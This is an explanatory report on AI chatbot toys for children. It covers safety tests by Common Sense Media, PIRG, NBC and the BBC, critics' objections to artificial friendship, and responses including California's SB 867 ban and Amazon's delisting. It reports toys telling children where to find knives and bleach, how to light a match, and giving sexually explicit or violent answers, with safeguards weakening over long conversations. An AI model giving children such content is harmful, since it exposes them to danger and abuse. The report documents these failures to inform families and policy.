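Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tested three toys: Curio's Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), its researchers set the accounts to ages between 6 and 13, asked prepared questions and played freely with the toys. They rated 27% of the replies unsuitable for children. These included content about self-harm and drugs, risky advice and unsafe role play.

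A child at home would probably hear a much smaller share of unsuitable replies, because the researchers were partly testing how the toys handled sensitive subjects. If 27% of replies in ordinary play were unsuitable, and each reply was independent, a child would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.73¹⁰) of hearing at least one in the first ten. Yet in Common Sense Media's own poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported an inappropriate remark. The organisation concludes that the true rate is much higher than parents report, but the two percentages are not comparable because the poll counted families and the test counted replies. Parents surely miss some remarks, though, and a third said they were unsure.

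PIRG's *Trouble in Toyland 2026*, published in November, covered seven AI toys. Two failed much as Kumma had a year earlier. The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy, gave researchers a ten-point list of places to find knives and explained how to light a match, Daily Voice reports. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, marketed for children as young as 3, told them where to find bleach and batteries. Both toys gave sexually explicit answers, and their safeguards became less reliable as conversations went on. Two other companies make these toys, so the problem is not limited to FoloToy. PIRG did not pick the seven toys at random, though, so two failures out of seven is a poor estimate of the failure rate across the market.

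NBC News easily coaxed a plush cat called Contixo AI Pixie-Paw into describing gang rape and executions in graphic detail, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*. *AI teddy for three-year-olds gave unprompted self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes how a BBC Wales reporter asked a £75 toy called Doubao how babies are made and then what "sexual" meant. The toy seems to have misheard her. It replied that it couldn't help with "killing you" and told her to call the emergency services. A safeguard had responded to the wrong words, which is a different fault from Kumma's. The BBC could not find out who makes the toy.

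Curio's Grem did better in the same test and referred sensitive questions, such as how to run away from home, to adults. But Grem was also one of the three toys tested for Common Sense Media's 27% figure. Each group wrote its own questions and set its own standard for a bad answer, so a parent cannot rank the toys by comparing the reports. The tests do show that Kumma was not the only toy to give bad answers, and they suggest that a toymaker can do much better, as FoloToy itself did by 2026.

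### The objection to artificial friends

Better filters would address most of PIRG's complaints about content but would not satisfy Fairplay, an American group that campaigns against companies' exploitation of children. In OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), Fairplay's programme director, Rachel Franz, criticises AI toys for "engendering false trust and friendship" and for displacing time with people and play that uses all the senses. A toy that never said anything unsuitable could still do both, and might do so more effectively because parents would have less reason to take it away.

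A related objection is that AI toys leave children less to do in play. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) says that "a good toy is 90% kid and 10% toy." Kumma supplies the half of the conversation that a child would have to invent for an ordinary bear.

Common Sense Media advises against AI toys for children 5 and under, who it says cannot reliably tell AI from real people, and urges caution for ages 6 to 12. Many parents seem to share its concern. In its poll, only 22% wanted an AI toy to be a companion and 56% explicitly did not, while 70% said it was very or extremely important that the toy help their child learn.

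The toys' defenders say good design can deal with the risks. Curio told the BBC that child safety guides its product development. The Toy Association, the American industry's trade body, points to more than 100 federal safety standards and tests that toys must meet, and to COPPA, the children's privacy law. Some toymakers want more rules. Paul Clarke, whose company Play Tech AI makes AI toys in Southampton, told the BBC, "We're crying out for the industry to be regulated."

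In March 2026, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued against California's proposed ban in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026). It objected that the ban would apply whatever safety measures a manufacturer took, keep potentially beneficial technology from children, and discourage the investment needed to make the toys safer. The tests give the first objection some support, because a blanket ban would treat a toy that directs a child to an adult the same as one that lists places to find knives. That difference matters much less to someone who objects to artificial friends in principle.

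Even critics see some possible benefits. Common Sense Media found that the toys could spark curiosity, tell stories built around a child's interests and handle simple requests when the voice recognition worked. It also says that a better-designed toy could in theory help a child's development if it did not foster dependence and added to human company instead of replacing it. R.J. Cross of PIRG took a more open position than Fairplay, saying in a statement quoted by Tangermann that people had not yet agreed how AI should figure in children's lives, or whether it should at all.

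Neither side has much evidence about how the toys affect children's development. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the California ban, cites studies in which children treated voice assistants as virtual agents and sometimes relied on them for guidance. Those studies make it plausible that a child would trust a talking bear too much, but they concern a different product and do not show lasting harm. As for benefits, Common Sense Media found no evidence that AI toys teach better than traditional toys or parents do. Dangol and colleagues watched children with AI toys, but their study included only eight children, and nobody in this dispute seems to have produced a study that follows children for years. Cross says the long-term effects will not be known until the first generation raised with such toys grows up.

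Franz complained in NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* that companies had released everything "with no regulation and no research". She is right about the research, but without it Fairplay also lacks proof of harm. So much of the disagreement is about who should have to prove their case before the toys go on sale.

### What toy safety law tests

For physical hazards, American law puts that burden on the company. A toy for children 12 or under must pass tests at an independent laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts. The mandatory standard, ASTM F963, covers hazards such as lead, small parts, magnets, batteries, flammability and excessive noise, but it includes no test of what a toy says.

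California's toy laws have the same gap. They are among the strictest in the country on toxic substances and choking hazards, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk* from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, but they address physical harms. That focus made sense when talking toys played recordings, because a manufacturer could listen to all of them. A bear like Kumma could pass every required test and still explain how to light a match.

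Lawmakers could not simply add conversation to the list of laboratory tests for toys. The lead content of a toy's paint stays the same after the toy leaves the factory, but a toymaker can change a chatbot's prompt or model overnight, and Kumma's owners could choose another model themselves, so a certificate issued before the sale would soon be out of date. A useful standard would have to require new tests after each significant change, with enough long conversations to catch occasional failures.

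The EU's new toy safety regulation requires toymakers to assess the mental health risks of connected toys, as Stan notes, but they do not have to comply until August 2030. The British government closed a call for evidence on toy safety and AI on 6 October 2026. A group of MPs and peers wanted faster action, and on 3 November they asked for AI toys to be taken off sale until independent tests showed they were safe, and for a ban on chatbot toys for under-16s.

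### Inquiries and bills in Washington

The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, two months before PIRG reported on Kumma. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they measure and limit their chatbots' effects on children. None of the seven was a toymaker. The commission used its power to study an industry, which can lead to a report or later cases but does not itself impose rules.

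In December 2025, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal sent letters to toymakers, including FoloToy, but the letters had no legal force.

The GUARD Act, which Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would go much further. As introduced, it would require companies to verify the age of everyone who uses their chatbots and to keep minors away from AI companions, which the bill defines as chatbots that simulate friendship or emotional interaction. The bill was written with chatbot apps in mind, but it applies to anyone who makes a chatbot available to people in the United States. A company selling a bear as a child's "AI friend" would have trouble arguing that the bear fell outside the definition. There were still no federal rules by December 2026. Tangermann wrote on 2 December that no rules kept young people from models that discuss unsuitable subjects.

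### California's four-year ban

California has gone furthest. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 867 on 10 September 2026, after the state Senate passed it 39–0 and the Assembly 74–1. The text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), bans anyone from making, selling or offering to a retailer a toy that includes a companion chatbot. California statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January, so the ban will run from 1 January 2027 until it expires on 1 January 2031.

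The age limit changed twice. The first version covered toys for children aged 12 or under, and a later one raised the limit to 18, which still appears in one paragraph of Padilla's press release. The enacted law applies to physical products "designed, marketed, or manufactured for use in play by children under 16".

The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. It exempts smart speakers that do not sustain such a relationship and video-game characters that can talk only about the game. A company might be able to argue that a toy with almost no memory, like Miko 3 in PIRG's 2025 tests, also falls outside the definition.

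Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, argued for it mainly by pointing to unsafe content and missing safeguards. He cited toys "providing children with explicit BDSM advice", although the published conversations of that kind were with adult researchers. But the law has no exception for toys with excellent safeguards. Its definition is based on companionship, so in effect it follows Fairplay's objection more closely than Padilla's.

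Padilla responds that four years will give the state time to write proper standards. However, the law doesn't require anyone to write them, and the ban will lapse in 2031 whether or not they exist.

The Civil Justice Association of California and the California Retailers Association opposed the bill. The Civil Justice Association said the definition of a toy was too vague and would invite lawsuits, which is a reasonable objection for products that appeal to all ages. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an order to stop it, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The state's Department of Justice expected to need four staff and up to about $850,000 a year for investigations and prosecutions, and said this work depended on new funding.

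California already had a law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243 of 2025, but it would have done little about Kumma's answers. The law requires a company that knows a user is a minor to take reasonable steps to stop its chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct, which doesn't cover a spoken explanation of kinks. FoloToy could also have said that it did not know users' ages, since Kumma had no age setting.

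Other states may follow California. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reported on 3 December that consumer advocates were pressing states for bans.

### Amazon changes its policy

Retailers moved faster than legislators. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that by 20 November 2026, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had taken down the toys that PIRG flagged in its new report. Similar toys remained on sale.

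Three days later, a coalition of more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of all chatbot toys marketed to, or likely to be used by, children under 16 until independent tests showed the toys were safe. It also wanted refunds for families who already had one. The coalition had counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, priced from $29 to $499. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as 3 while giving its age range elsewhere as 16 to 18. Daily Voice reports that Amazon first responded that outside sellers had to comply with the law, which, as the testing rules show, had few requirements for what a toy could say.

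Amazon had changed its position by 2 December. *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was removing AI toys from brands it had not approved and setting new safety and privacy requirements for sellers. Fairplay listed Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo and Contixo among the brands affected. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reported that Amazon also said it would not sell the toys in California once the ban took effect. eBay had not made similar changes.

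Curio was on that list even though its toys had done fairly well with PIRG and the BBC on unsuitable content, so Amazon was evidently not just removing the toys with the worst answers. Privacy may have been a factor, since PIRG found again in 2026 that Curio's Grok rocket listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on. Franz told Newsweek that it was unclear how Amazon would approve toys in future (Giella, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, 2026). She wanted the process to be transparent and to involve experts on child development. She also said that a few AI toys had "slipped through the cracks", while AI companions marketed to adults stayed on sale.

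### Sales from a toymaker's own website

Amazon's checks do not cover a bear that its maker sells directly, and AFP found Kumma back on sale on FoloToy's own website in November 2025. None of the binding measures was in force then. The table shows how each measure, by its terms, would apply to such a sale.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Would it reach Kumma on FoloToy's website? |
|---|---|---|
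| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | A study of seven chatbot companies | No |
| Senators' letters | Sent to FoloToy and five others in December 2025 | Yes, but only with questions |
| GUARD Act | Not law | Probably, by requiring age checks and excluding minors |
| California's Senate Bill 867 | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 | Probably, for sales to Californians |
| Amazon's approval of brands | Introduced; details unclear | No |

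California's ban applies to any person who sells such a toy, with no exception for manufacturers or online sales. Saying that Kumma is also offered to adults would be a weak defence for FoloToy, because the product is a teddy bear and so much of the company's marketing is about children. An earlier draft of the bill covered products "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for children, which would have given more weight to the company's stated intent. Under the final wording, how a company markets the toy also counts.

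FoloToy might do better to sell Kumma as two separate products, a plain plush bear for children and a talking box for adults. This is possible in principle because the electronics come out of the bear in one box. If it did, a court would have to decide whether the two together were a toy.

The ban would be hard to enforce in any case. A Californian could sue, but collecting damages from a very small company in Singapore that ships from China could cost more than the damages themselves. The ban also doesn't cover bears that families already own. FoloToy could comply fully by refusing orders from California and keep selling Kumma in the rest of the country.
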